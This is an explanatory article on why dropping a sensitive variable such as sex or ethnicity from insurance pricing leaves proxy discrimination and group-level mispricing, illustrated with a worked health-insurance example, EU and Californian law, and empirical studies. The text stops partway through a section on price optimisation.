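# Why removing a sensitive variable from insurance pricing does not remove group-level bias

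## How is an insurance premium built, and which variables may be left out?

Insurers set prices before they know what a customer's losses will be. They sort customers by characteristics such as age, address or type of car, estimate what each group will cost, and charge accordingly. Many legal systems forbid insurers to sort by certain characteristics, such as sex or race, even where those characteristics predict claims. Insurers usually respond by deleting the forbidden characteristic from the pricing model and leaving the rest unchanged. If they delete sex, two people who differ only in sex get the same quote. But the remaining characteristics can still stand in for sex, and women or men as a group may pay more or less than their claims cost.

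### From claims to a price

Every premium is built on the pure premium, which is the expected claim cost of a policy before expenses, tax and profit. *Balance and Fairness Through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin, 2026) starts from an idealised version that assumes each policyholder has a true average cost. An insurer that charged everyone exactly that amount would break even, because good and bad luck cancel out in a large portfolio. But nobody can observe the true average, since a careless driver may go years without an accident. Insurers therefore use the characteristics recorded in their databases and average claim costs over similar policyholders. A rating factor is a characteristic of the policyholder or the insured object that the premium may depend on.

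Averaging requires a count of claims and the exposure, which is the amount of insured time observed, measured in policy-years. A policy in force for six months contributes half a policy-year. The claim frequency is the number of claims divided by exposure, and the pure premium is the claim frequency times the average cost of a claim. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) uses a small invented health insurance portfolio. Each cell below shows that portfolio's claims divided by policy-years.

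| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 32 / 133 = 0.241 | 4 / 24 = 0.167 | 36 / 157 = 0.229 |
| Non-smokers | 28 / 131 = 0.214 | 48 / 301 = 0.159 | 76 / 432 = 0.176 |
| All | 60 / 264 = 0.227 | 52 / 325 = 0.160 | 112 / 589 = 0.190 |

If we assume for simplicity that every claim costs €1,000, the pure premium for a smoker of unknown sex is €229. The table also shows why exposure matters. One more claim among the smoking men would raise their pure premium from €167 to €208, while one more among the non-smoking men would raise theirs from €159 to €163.

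Two factors with two levels each make four cells, but ten factors with three levels each make 59,049. Most of those are empty or nearly empty, so insurers estimate costs by regression instead of by counting. The usual model is multiplicative, with a base price and a multiplier for each characteristic. With a base of €400, a multiplier of 1.3 for young drivers and one of 0.9 for low mileage, a young driver who drives little pays 400 × 1.3 × 0.9 = €468. Statisticians call this a regression with a log link. The model adds the effects of the factors into a score and then takes its exponential, which turns the sum into a product. The score can come from a generalized linear model, the actuary's standard tool, or from machine learning methods such as boosted trees and neural networks. Most insurers' commercial IT systems are built for the multiplicative form.

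An insurer typically does this calculation twice. The technical premium is its most accurate internal estimate of what a policy will cost. The commercial premium, written π below, is what the customer pays. Denuit and colleagues exclude taxes, commissions and general expenses from it. The commercial premium tends to be simpler, dropping some factors and grouping others into coarser bands. Any difference between the two premiums is a transfer between customers. A customer with a technical premium of €500 who pays €450 receives €50 from other customers. Insurers watch these transfers because customers who pay too much have a reason to leave for a competitor, while those who pay too little have a reason to stay, a problem known as adverse selection. In the European Union, sex generally affects the technical premium but never enters the commercial one. Denuit and colleagues hold that fairness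 matters only for the commercial premium, because the technical premium never reaches a customer.

### Pricing with and without the sensitive variable

Y stands for claims, X for the permitted rating factors, and S for the sensitive variable, a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity that is illegal or publicly controversial to use in pricing. Lindholm and colleagues name two premiums that can be derived from these variables.

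The best-estimate premium is E[Y | X, S], the expected claims given everything known, including the sensitive variable S. In the health portfolio it is €241 for a smoking woman and €167 for a smoking man. The unawareness premium is E[Y | X], the expected claims given only the permitted rating factors X, and it is €229 for both. (Denuit and colleagues include the sensitive variable in X, so they write the best-estimate price as E[Y | X].) Dropping a variable usually reduces accuracy, and here the unawareness premium is €12 too low for the woman and €62 too high for the man.

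It is still the right price for smokers taken together, and actuaries have a name for that property. A premium has autocalibration if policyholders who pay the same premium have average claims equal to that premium. In symbols, E[Y | π = p] = p for every premium level p. Suppose 1,000 customers pay €300 each and another 1,000 pay €500 each:

| Premium | Premium income | Expected claims, with autocalibration | Expected claims, with overall balance only |
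|---|---|---|---|
| €300 | €300,000 | €300,000 | €350,000 |
| €500 | €500,000 | €500,000 | €450,000 |

Total claims are €800,000 in both cases, so the insurer's accounts balance either way. But in the last column, everyone on the higher premium pays €50 towards the claims of someone on the lower one. Denuit and colleagues cite evidence that premiums from boosted trees and neural networks can differ greatly from observed claim totals, though actuaries can correct this afterwards.

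Autocalibration can hold even when groups paying the same premium have different average costs. The 157 policy-years of smokers at €229 bring in €36,000, exactly the cost of their 36 claims. The condition therefore holds, although the women among them cost an average of €241 a year and the men €167.

### The European rule on sex

*Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004) is the European Union's law on equal treatment of men and women in access to goods and services. Its definitions of direct and indirect discrimination have shaped much of the actuarial debate. Direct discrimination occurs when a provider treats one person less favourably, on grounds of sex, than it would treat another in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies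 it and the means are appropriate and necessary. A tariff with separate columns for men and women is direct discrimination. A surcharge for powerful engines may be indirect discrimination if men drive most of the powerful cars, although the insurer can offer a justification for it.

For contracts concluded after 21 December 2007, Article 5(1) of the directive prohibited insurers from varying individuals' premiums or benefits by sex. Article 5(2) let member states opt out and keep proportionate differences where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. By 2011, every member state allowed insurers to differentiate by sex in at least one type of insurance.

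A Belgian consumer association, Test-Achats, and two private individuals challenged the Belgian law that made use of the opt-out, and Belgium's constitutional court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the Court declared Article 5(2) invalid with effect from 21 December 2012. It reasoned that the directive was based on the premise that men and women are in comparable situations as buyers of insurance, and that an exemption with no end date worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment. This reasoning did not depend on the quality of the statistics, so a variable can be prohibited even if it predicts claims very well.

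The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) interpret the ruling but do not bind the Court. Under this reading, the ban covers only new contracts, meaning those for which a party gives the necessary consent on or after 21 December 2012. A policy that renews automatically is not new, so some sex-based prices could outlast the deadline. Insurers may also keep collecting data on sex and use them for reserves, internal pricing, reinsurance and advertising aimed at one sex, so long as no individual's premium or benefits differ as a result. This permission matters because nobody can check how a premium treats women and men without knowing customers' sex.

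Under point 17 of the guidelines, insurers may keep using variables correlated with sex "as long as they are true risk factors in their own right". In the Commission's motor insurance example, they may use engine size, even if men statistically drive more powerful cars, but not the driver's height or weight. Denuit and colleagues take this to mean that insurers must remove a feature that has no effect on claims and is present only because it tracks sex, but may keep a real risk factor even if it produces some indirect discrimination.

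That test determines which variables may enter a tariff, but not how much weight each should have. An insurer can therefore use only factors that pass the Commission's test and still engage in proxy discrimination, in which permitted factors stand in for the sensitive variable because they are correlated with it. Lindholm and colleagues illustrate this with ethnicity. In some countries, native language closely predicts ethnicity but has little effect of its own on claims, so in a price it acts almost entirely as a proxy. Diabetes raises health costs directly but is also more common in some ethnic groups, so a model that omits ethnicity may attribute to diabetes costs that have another cause.

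Proxying is also narrower than indirect discrimination in the legal sense. In a shorter article for actuaries in *Insurance Pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023) find two separate ideas in the directive's definition: that permitted factors should not act as a proxy for sex, and that the outcome should not disadvantage either sex. They treat only the first as having a settled mathematical form. The second is called disparate impact, a term with its own meaning in US law, and has several competing formulations.

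### Marital status in California

A removal is under way in California. In September 2026 the state's insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, proposed to stop car insurers from using marital status, as Insurance Journal reported in *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (2026). The rules there come from Proposition 103, an initiative that voters passed in 1988. Car premiums must depend on the driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of driving experience, in decreasing order of importance. The commissioner may then allow optional factors with a substantial relationship to the risk of loss, and marital status has been one of them since 1996, alongside such things as vehicle type and academic standing. State regulations rule out race, religion, age and several other characteristics altogether. Gender joined them on 1 January 2019, under rules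 announced in the California Department of Insurance's *Commissioner issues regulations prohibiting gender discrimination in automobile insurance rates* (2019). (A ban on age next to a compulsory factor for years of driving experience is a fair illustration of how close a permitted variable can sit to a forbidden one.)

Two months before the proposal, Lara's side had won a court case over the marital status factor. Unmarried drivers had sued, alleging that insurers violated state civil rights law by charging them roughly $56 to $100 more than married drivers. On 16 July the California Court of Appeal held in *Ison v. Lara* (2026) that the existing insurance regulation took precedence over the civil rights statute. The drivers did not dispute that marital status is related to the risk of loss. Egelko, in *Car insurers can set higher rates for drivers who are unmarried*, reported that the judges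 split two to one and that, according to the evidence, unmarried drivers had more accidents and filed more claims.

Lara justifies the change by saying that marital status has "nothing to do with how someone behaves behind the wheel". He may be right that marriage doesn't improve anyone's driving, but a factor can predict claims without causing them. If unmarried drivers do cost more to insure, removing the factor will shift that cost to the premiums of married drivers, or to the charge for whichever permitted factors are more common among the unmarried. The California Department of Insurance's *2026 Press Releases* (2026) list no adoption up to 13 November, so the change was still only a proposal at that point.

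### Price gaps and mispricing

The Californian plaintiffs complained that one group pays more than another. That is a price gap, and one can measure it without knowing anything about claims. Mispricing is a mismatch between what a group pays and what its claims cost. People call both of them bias, and the two can point in opposite directions. The health portfolio, again at €1,000 a claim, gives these averages per policy-year under three tariffs:

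| Tariff | Women pay | Men pay | Women's claims minus premium | Men's claims minus premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate premium | €227 | €160 | €0 | €0 |
| Unawareness premium | €203 | €180 | +€24 | −€20 |
| One price for everybody | €190 | €190 | +€37 | −€30 |

Under the unawareness premium, women pay €23 more than men on average because more of them smoke. The tariff therefore looks biased against women if we compare only prices, but against men if we compare prices with claims, because women pay €24 less than their claims cost and men pay €20 more. Removing sex from the tariff cuts the price gap by about two thirds, from €67 under the best-estimate premium, but introduces mispricing that the best-estimate premium did not have.

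## Why does a premium that ignores a group still misprice it?

The unawareness premium in the health portfolio ignores sex, yet women pay €24 a year less than their claims cost and men pay €20 more. Both figures are calculated from the four cells of the portfolio that Lindholm and colleagues invented, at €1,000 per claim. Smoking was in fact more common among women than among men in Sweden during the 2000s.

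### How sex gets back into the price

An insurer that may not use sex simply pools women and men, which gives 0.229 claims a year for smokers and 0.176 for non-smokers. Nobody needs to know any customer's sex to work this out. But each of these prices is also a weighted average of what women and men cost:

E[Y | X] = Σ E[Y | X, S = s] · P(S = s | X)

The sum runs over the groups s, and P(S = s | X) is the share of group s among customers with rating factors X. Women account for 133 of the 157 smoking policy-years, which is 85%, but for only 131 of the 432 non-smoking ones, which is 30%. The two prices are therefore

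- smokers: 0.2406 × 0.847 + 0.1667 × 0.153 = 0.229
- non-smokers: 0.2137 × 0.303 + 0.1595 × 0.697 = 0.176

Because 85% of the smokers in this portfolio are women, the average cost used to price smokers gives women's costs 85% of the weight. Averaging therefore implicitly infers sex from smoking, even though the insurer has not tried to guess anyone's sex and may not even hold the data.

Smokers pay €53 a year more than non-smokers, but smoking adds only €27 to a woman's expected claims and €7 to a man's. Most of the surcharge covers the higher claims of women, but men who smoke pay it too.

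If smokers and non-smokers both had the same share of women as the whole portfolio, 45%, smokers would pay €200 and non-smokers €184. Proxying therefore adds €29 to the price for smokers and takes €8 off the price for non-smokers. The €200 and €184 prices are the discrimination-free premiums, a remedy that a later section covers.

### The gaps inside each price

Comparing the two prices with the claims in the four cells gives the following, with differences worked out before rounding:

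| | Claims per policy-year | Premium | Claims minus premium | Total gap, in claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women who smoke | 0.241 | 0.229 | +0.011 | +1.5 |
| Men who smoke | 0.167 | 0.229 | −0.063 | −1.5 |
| Women who do not smoke | 0.214 | 0.176 | +0.038 | +5.0 |
| Men who do not smoke | 0.159 | 0.176 | −0.016 | −5.0 |

The conditional bias, E[Y − π | π, S], is the average of claims minus premium over members of one group who pay the same premium. It is positive where the group pays too little and negative where it pays too much. At each price, the groups' total gaps cancel, as autocalibration requires. Yet women's premiums cover 89% of their claims (53.5 of 60), while men's cover 112% of theirs (58.5 against 52). Lindholm and colleagues calculate that women cause 53.6% of the whole portfolio's costs and cover 47.8%.

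The gaps are very uneven, and a little algebra explains why. Write Δ(x) for the difference in expected claims between a woman and a man who share the rating factors x. It is €74 for smokers and €54 for non-smokers. At the price for x, the conditional bias is

- for women: Δ(x) · P(man | x)
- for men: −Δ(x) · P(woman | x)

A group that makes up most of a price band pulls the price close to its own cost, and the minority bears the difference. Men are 15% of smokers, so each smoking man overpays by €63 in order that each smoking woman can underpay by €11. (That €63 rests on four claims. Whether a gap of this kind could be chance is a matter for statistical testing, which comes later.)

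In this portfolio both groups of women underpay and both groups of men overpay, so the errors do not cancel in the totals by sex. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich, 2026) points out that overcharges and undercharges can cancel within a group, so that every group's average gap is zero while individual premiums are still wrong. The conditional bias therefore compares claims and premiums at each price level, not only over the group as a whole.

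Denuit and colleagues found the same pattern in 677,991 French motor policies, using vehicle age as S. They divided the cars into three age bands, sorted the premiums into ten bins, and adjusted the premiums until income roughly matched claims in every bin. Within a bin, the gap between claims and premiums still differed clearly across age bands. The paper says vehicle age was not used to set the price, but includes it in the list of rating variables. The result therefore better supports the claim that groups can be mispriced even when income matches claims at each price than the claim that leaving out a variable caused the mispricing.

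### Why the two effects pull in opposite directions

Proxying and conditional bias both come from Δ(x), the cost difference that sex still makes among people with the same rating factors. The effect of proxying on the price for x is

Δ(x) · [P(woman | x) − P(woman)]

Proxying adds €74 × (0.847 − 0.448), or about €29, to a smoker's premium and €54 × (0.303 − 0.448), or about −€8, to a non-smoker's. Adding the conditional bias of women at the same price, Δ(x) · P(man | x), cancels P(woman | x) and leaves Δ(x) · P(man), which does not depend on how well smoking predicts sex. For a smoking woman the sum is €41, of which proxying adds €29 to her premium and she still does not pay €11. For a non-smoking woman the sum is €30. Non-smokers are mostly men, so proxying takes €8 off her premium, and she underpays by €38.

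The conditional bias measures how far a woman's premium remains below what women cost to insure. Proxying passes on part of her group's extra cost, so every euro it adds to her premium reduces the conditional bias by a euro.

The same split works for the sexes as a whole. Women's claims cost €67 a year more than men's:

- €7 of this is the cost of smoking itself, since half of the women smoke and only 7% of the men do.
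- €16 is proxying. It reaches women's premiums because smokers are mostly women.
- €44 is conditional bias. Women underpay by €24 and men overpay by €20.

The smoking surcharge is partly a surcharge for being female, and men pay for women's claims, so both sexes have a valid complaint. Lindholm and colleagues concentrate on the women's complaint and mention the men's only briefly, as possible "reverse discrimination" that may lead to adverse selection. Denuit and colleagues base their whole notion of fairness on whether premiums match claims. Much of the disagreement over remedies comes from this difference in emphasis.

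A thought experiment makes the opposition easier to see. Keep the expected cost in each of the four cells, the number of women and the number of smokers, and change only how many of the smokers are women:

| Women among smokers | Smokers pay | Non-smokers pay | Average price, women minus men | Women's claims minus premium | Men's claims minus premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €174 | €191 | €6 | +€26 | −€21 |
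| 45% (smoking unrelated to sex) | €200 | €184 | €0 | +€33 | −€27 |
| 85% (the actual portfolio) | €229 | €176 | €23 | +€24 | −€20 |
| 100% | €241 | €173 | €40 | +€17 | −€13 |

Mispricing is largest when smoking habits give no information about sex, and it shrinks as they give more. Lindholm and colleagues measure it as the average squared difference between the unawareness premium and the best-estimate premium, E[Var(E[Y | X, S] | X)]. The square root is €25 in the actual portfolio and would be €30 if smoking were unrelated to sex. It falls to zero if the permitted factors reveal sex completely, because the insurer then charges exactly the sex-based price even though it has dropped sex from its tariff.

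When women make up only 10% of smokers, smokers pay less than non-smokers, even though smoking raises expected claims for both sexes. Their price is low because most of them are men, who have lower claims. Lindholm and colleagues call this masking, because the effect of sex hides the effect of smoking. Without proxying, the price would respond more strongly to smoking. Proxying can therefore understate a risk factor as well as exaggerate it, and it does not always work against the group that a law is meant to protect. If the labels "woman" and "man" were swapped in the original portfolio, the same arithmetic would apply to men.

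The prices for smokers in the table range from €174 to €241, although the expected cost of a male smoker and of a female smoker stays the same in every row. The price varies only because the other customers change. *What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) bases its definition of proxy discrimination on this dependence. It considers two portfolios with the same mix of rating factors, the same mix of groups and the same expected claims for each combination of rating factors and group. The portfolios differ only in how the rating factors and groups are associated. A pricing method avoids proxy discrimination if it charges a customer the same in both. The unawareness premium generally fails this test.

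The paper also contains an example in which the strength of the proxy varies from customer to customer. The only permitted factor is age. Women in the portfolio are 35 on average and men 45, both with a standard deviation of 10, and there are as many women as men. Expected health claims equal the policyholder's age, plus 20 for women between 20 and 40 because of possible pregnancies, minus 10 for men. At three ages the formula gives:

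| Age | Share of women | Women's expected claims | Men's expected claims | Unawareness premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 82% | 45 | 15 | 39.5 |
| 40 | 50% | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| 60 | 12% | 60 | 50 | 51.2 |

At 25 the price is close to the expected cost of a woman, and at 60 it is close to that of a man. At 40 age doesn't predict sex, and the price is 15 away from the expected cost of either sex. The few young men in the portfolio fare worst, paying 39.5 for expected claims of 15. In a simulation by Lindholm and colleagues, the mean squared error of the price as a forecast of claims over the whole portfolio was 100 with sex included, all of it due to chance that no tariff could remove, and 197 without it.

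### When proxy discrimination is material

A correlation between a rating factor and a sensitive variable does not by itself distort any price. *What is fair?* gives two conditions that must hold together:

- X predicts S, so that P(S = s | X) differs from P(S = s) for some customers.
- S still affects expected claims once X is known, so that E[Y | X, S] differs between groups.

With two groups, the proxy effect is the product of these two quantities, so it is zero whenever either is zero. Both conditions are therefore necessary for a proxy effect, and together they are sufficient if they hold for the same customers. With three or more groups, they are still necessary but no longer sufficient, because the contributions of different groups may cancel.

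Suppose S adds nothing to the prediction of cost once X is known. In the health portfolio, smokers of both sexes would then cost the same, say €229, and non-smokers of both sexes would cost €176. Women would still pay €23 a year more than men on average, because more of them smoke, and they would also cost €23 more. The unawareness premium would equal the best-estimate premium, with no proxying and no conditional bias. Lindholm and colleagues suggest that telematics (data on how a car is driven) might achieve this in motor insurance. If sex affects accidents only through driving behaviour, and the insurer observes that behaviour, knowing a driver's sex would not improve the prediction. This assumes that the data capture everything relevant, which an insurer would have to check.

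Even in this benign case, group membership can help predict aspects of claims other than their average. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two permitted factors. One sets the average claim, and the other affects only how widely claims scatter around it. The premium equals the average claim, so it carries no information about the scatter, but a sensitive variable with a correlation of 0.9 to the second factor does. Two groups paying the same premium then have the same average claim but different chances of a very large one. This violates strict sufficiency, which requires that group membership provide no further information about claims once the premium is known, but it satisfies the weak form, which concerns only averages.

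If S instead affects claims but is independent of X, the permitted factors carry no information about the group, so there is no proxy discrimination. But the mispricing remains, and it was largest in that row of the thought experiment above, where women paid €33 less than their cost and men paid €27 more. An insurer could therefore pass every test for proxies and still charge one group for another's claims.

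### The comparison with omitted-variable bias

Economists call one part of this problem omitted-variable bias. If a regression leaves out a variable that affects the outcome, the remaining variables pick up part of its effect. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, describe proxy discrimination as the special case in which the omitted variable is the protected characteristic. *What is fair?* takes essentially the same view.

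The smoker example fits the textbook formula. Let X be 1 for a smoker and 0 otherwise, let S be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and suppose that

Y = a + b·X + c·S + noise

Fitting this to the four cells by least squares, with exposure as the weight, gives about €22 for smoking (b) and €58 for being a woman (c). If the insurer drops S, the coefficient on smoking becomes b + c·d, where d is the share of women among smokers minus their share among non-smokers, here 0.54. That is 22 + 58 × 0.54, or about €53, the surcharge from before. (The equation allows only one smoking effect for both sexes, so its €22 is a compromise between the €27 for women and the €7 for men.)

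Researchers differ on whether to describe the bias in causal terms. Huang and Hooker say that the protected characteristic has a causal effect on the outcome and that the other variable correlates with that characteristic. Lindholm and colleagues make no causal assumptions. They argue that associations between customers' characteristics often arise by chance from who bought a policy from a particular insurer, and that nobody sufficiently understands the causal structure of a tariff with many factors. This difference does not change how the premium is calculated, but it matters for interpreting the €22, which is an effect of smoking only if the smokers and non-smokers in the data do not differ in some other way that affects their health.

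An economist who wants to know how smoking affects health would consider the €53 surcharge wrong and look for a better estimate. An insurer wants to forecast claims, and the price with that surcharge has the smallest squared error of all prices that ignore sex. More data or a more flexible model will not remove the surcharge, because a better model comes closer to E[Y | X], in which the other variables still act as proxies for sex.

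Omitted-variable bias also concerns only the coefficient. The contribution of sex to claims has two parts:

c·S = c·E[S | X] + c·(S − E[S | X])

The part of S's effect that smoking habits can predict, c·E[S | X], becomes part of the price. The unpredictable part, c·(S − E[S | X]), stays in the error term. It averages to zero among smokers and among non-smokers, but not among smoking women or smoking men, where it is the conditional bias. Someone who only compares the model's coefficients with and without S will therefore find the proxying but miss the mispricing.

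### Why deleting the proxies is a poor cure

Deleting smoking as well, because it carries information about sex, removes the proxying but moves both sexes' premiums further from their claims. Everybody in the health portfolio then pays €190. Women pay 84% of their claims instead of 89%, and men pay 119% instead of 112%. Smoking women, the most expensive customers, underpay by €50 instead of €11. The typical distance from the best-estimate premium, measured as before, grows from €25 to €35. A few customers do gain, namely smoking men, who overpay by €23 instead of €63.

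Hansen and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general. They measure how much a tariff's classes differ in group composition and how far its premiums are from each customer's expected cost. If expected cost takes finitely many values, there is a minimum difference in composition below which a tariff must misprice somebody. In the health portfolio, four classes that each contain only one sex give no error, two classes with 85% and 30% women give a typical error of €25, and a single class gives €35.

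Smoking is also a real risk factor, so deleting it creates a second omitted variable. Any remaining factor that correlates with smoking will absorb part of its effect, just as smoking absorbed part of the effect of sex. The insurer would have to delete those factors too, and it is hard to say where to stop. Lindholm and colleagues give an example of where this can lead when they discuss demographic parity, which requires prices to be independent of the protected variable. An insurer whose only useful factor has a correlation of just 0.1 with that variable would have to charge everybody the same price, while a competitor with slightly different customers and a correlation of zero could keep using the factor. The same objection applies to a rule that deletes every correlated factor.

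Deletion makes more sense for a factor with no effect of its own on claims, such as native language where it only tracks ethnicity. The insurer then loses no information about the customer's own risk except what the factor reveals about the group. But the group's extra cost remains, and whatever part of it the proxy used to pass on becomes conditional bias, which other customers pay for.

Regulators sometimes remove proxies outright. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) gives the example of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act in the United States, which defines genetic information broadly enough to include family medical history. It also describes how regulators in Washington State moved to restrict or ban credit-based insurance scores because they were concerned that the scores act as proxies for race and socioeconomic status. According to the paper, restrictions on proxies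 often require statistical evidence of how relevant the variable is to the risk and whether excluding it would reduce indirect discrimination. The smoker example suggests also asking for evidence of how the exclusion would change the gap between each group's premiums and its claims.

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a way to keep contentious variables such as postcodes and credit scores while removing their proxy effect, which retains more predictive accuracy than banning them. In the health portfolio, that means keeping smoking in the tariff but reducing its surcharge from €53 to something closer to the cost of smoking itself. Women would then pay even less of their claims than they do under the unawareness premium, because proxying had narrowed the gap.

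## What has happened to prices where a variable was banned?

Researchers can also use Pope and Sydnor's method to measure proxying in a real tariff. They price the same policies twice, once by dropping the sensitive variable and once by this method, and attribute the difference to proxies. Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, did this for a German car insurer. They used policies from 2011, the year before the European ban on pricing by sex took effect, so they were forecasting the ban's effect on one tariff. Evidence on prices after a ban comes from Britain and California.

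### A German car insurer

Aseervatham and colleagues analysed 36,362 liability policies, each with a single permitted driver, so the policyholder's sex was also the driver's. They first tried to explain the number of accidents using the insurer's rating factors, but one year of claims was too little data to recover the tariff. They instead estimated how much each characteristic added to the premium. A regulator without claims data could easily do the same. But the method uses the insurer's old prices as a measure of risk, so any mistake in the old tariff carries over into the results.

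Men paid €470 a year on average and women €457. Much larger differences appear when men and women of the same age and with the same other characteristics are compared:

| Age | Women's premium minus men's |
|---|---|
| 17–20 | −€85 |
| 21–25 | −€129 |
| 26–30 | −€9 |
| 41–45 | +€8 |
| 71–75 | +€37 |
| 81–85 | +€42 |

A ban should therefore help young men and old women, at the expense of young women and old men.

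Dropping sex from the regression reduced the share of variation in premiums it explained only slightly, from 74.8% to 74.2%. For most ages the resulting prices were almost the same as those from Pope and Sydnor's method, so the other factors were barely acting as proxies for sex. The exceptions were the youngest and oldest drivers, especially young women, who would pay noticeably less than under a tariff without proxies. Part of the explanation is that among drivers aged 21 to 25, men's cars averaged 78 kilowatts of engine power and women's 59, and no rating factor correlated as strongly with sex in any other age group.

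Even there the correlation was only about 0.3. In simulated data, Aseervatham and colleagues found that with a correlation of 0.6, about 30% of the direct sex gap remained after sex was removed. They also warn that insurers could easily strengthen the proxies, for example by letting the effect of engine power vary with age.

However, their benchmark is less strict than the discrimination-free premium. They average over sex using the shares of women and men in each age group, whereas the discrimination-free premium uses the same shares for everybody. Women held about 35% of the policies overall but about 62% of those for drivers aged 21 to 25. With a gap of €129 between comparable men and women, age alone lowers the price for that age group by 129 × (0.62 − 0.35), or about €35. None of this counts as proxying under their benchmark, so the finding that proxies matter little applies to engine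 power, mileage and similar factors, but not to age.

### British and Californian prices after the bans

Before the ban, forecasters agreed that young women would pay more for car insurance but disagreed on how much. A study for the German insurance association predicted an 11% rise, according to Insurance Post's *Young women could see 11% rise in car premiums*. When the ban took effect, Actuarial Post's *‘Unfair' insurance Christmas present from EU* put the increase for the youngest women at up to 30% in many cases.

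A later survey by the AA, a British motoring organisation, was close to the lower figure. ITIJ's *Industry adapts to gender rule* reported that premiums had risen by about 12% for women aged 17 to 22 and stayed roughly flat for men of the same age. A simple before-and-after comparison does not separate the ban's effect from other changes in car insurance in those years. The rating agency Fitch, for example, attributed the general fall in British premiums mainly to long-run trends. But young men and young women bought from the same market, so a general trend would not easily explain why only the women's premiums rose.

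Average prices for men and women still differed after the ban. Ledger Insights' *The impact of tech on insurance discrimination* cites a figure from the comparison site Confused.com that puts the average gap immediately after the ban at £27. More than twelve years later, the consumer organisation Which?, in *Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms*, compared quotes from another comparison site, Quotezone, for the first quarter of 2025. Customers who chose the title "Mr" received higher average quotes than customers with other titles at both age 30 (over £1,100) and age 60 (under £500). Both comparison sites told Which? that insurers do not use the title directly to set prices.

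These raw averages do not show how much of the gap is due to proxying. If men drive more powerful cars or cover more miles, they would pay more even under a tariff with no proxying. Splitting the British gap into real risk and proxying, as with the health portfolio, would require claims data.

Occupation is a contested case because men or women dominate many jobs. According to Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance*, Fitch holds that a job can be a risk factor in its own right. One survey found that owners of mobile discos paid the highest premiums, and they probably do much of their driving late at night, when fatal accidents are most common. That is a good reason to let insurers use occupation, but occupation, like smoking in the health portfolio, may still reflect part of the effect of sex.

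California offers a cleaner comparison, because other American states continued to allow pricing by sex. *Gender Neutral Pricing and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) uses differences in timing and between states to separate the effect of California's ban from general trends. The gap between men's and women's premiums narrowed by 6 percentage points, so the remaining rating factors did not fully restore the old prices. As in Britain, young men, the riskiest group, paid less and young women paid more. The 6-point drop does not show what share of the gap remained, because that depends on the gap's original size.

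The German and British results are compatible because they measure different things. Aseervatham and colleagues isolate the part of the German price that comes from proxies, and their results suggest that the proxies are weak. The British quotes, which suggest a gap that has lasted for years, also include every real difference in what men and women drive and how they drive.

### Ethnicity and credit scores

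Insurers rarely hold data on ethnicity, so direct evidence on it is scarce. Lindholm and colleagues, in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, had an unusual portfolio of car policies from around the year 2000. A large multinational insurer had recorded each policyholder's ethnicity, which it used to monitor who was buying insurance but not to set prices. The data cover 41,608 claims, and to protect confidentiality the groups appear only as numbers:

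| Group | Policy-years | Claims per policy-year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,317 | 0.365 |
| 2 | 3,925 | 0.246 |
| 3 | 14,363 | 0.234 |
| 4 | 20,240 | 0.259 |
| 5 | 112,667 | 0.238 |

Lindholm and colleagues trained neural networks on the claims and calculated the best-estimate, unawareness and discrimination-free premiums. Averaged over all ethnic groups, the unawareness and discrimination-free premiums stayed within about 1.5% of the best-estimate premium at every age. The differences were largest for young drivers in group 1, whose unawareness premium differed from the best estimate by more than 5%.

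Bayes Business School reports in *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* that the proxy effect would lead standard pricing models to charge young members of one minority more than if ethnicity had no direct or indirect influence. Yet these drivers probably also pay less than their claims cost, because Group 1 has by far the most claims and a price that pools it with other groups should be below its own expected cost, as it is for smoking women in the health portfolio.

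An insurer that checked only overall accuracy would have missed this, because leaving out ethnicity raised the prediction error on policies held back for testing by only about 0.04%. The rise was small because the affected drivers are a small part of the portfolio. These prices are good evidence that ordinary rating factors can act as a proxy for ethnicity. But they are modelled technical prices from one insurer in an undisclosed country more than twenty years ago, so they are weak evidence of how strongly those factors do so in a tariff today.

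In the United States the argument about race has centred on credit-based insurance scores, which predict claims from a customer's credit history. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, examined their use in car insurance in 2007. It found that Black and Hispanic customers had lower scores on average, but that the scores still predicted claims after controls for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income. It concluded that the scores had little effect as a proxy for race and ethnicity. Little of the large price gap between groups therefore came from proxying, at least in the tariffs of that time.

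The dispute continued when Washington State tried to ban credit scores. Huang and Hooker found signs of proxying for race in the prices quoted by 34 Illinois car insurers. Their test covered whole tariffs and neighbourhoods, so it does not overturn the Commission's conclusion about credit scores, but it does make extending that conclusion to modern prices in general unsafe.

### Why a fair cost model need not give a fair price

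Most remedies for proxying apply to the estimate of what a customer will cost, but the price also depends on competition and what the insurer thinks the customer will accept. Huang and Hooker cite two 2025 papers, one by Huang and Shimao and one by the same two researchers with Khern-am-nuai, which found that fairness constraints on the cost model do not necessarily produce fair market prices. Customers' responses and price optimisation can undo the effect of the constraints.

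Price optimisation means adjusting the margin to how readily a customer would go elsewhere. Economists measure this by the price elasticity e, the percentage of sales lost when the price rises by 1%. In a simple textbook model, a seller with unit cost c makes the most profit by charging

p = c · e / (e − 1)

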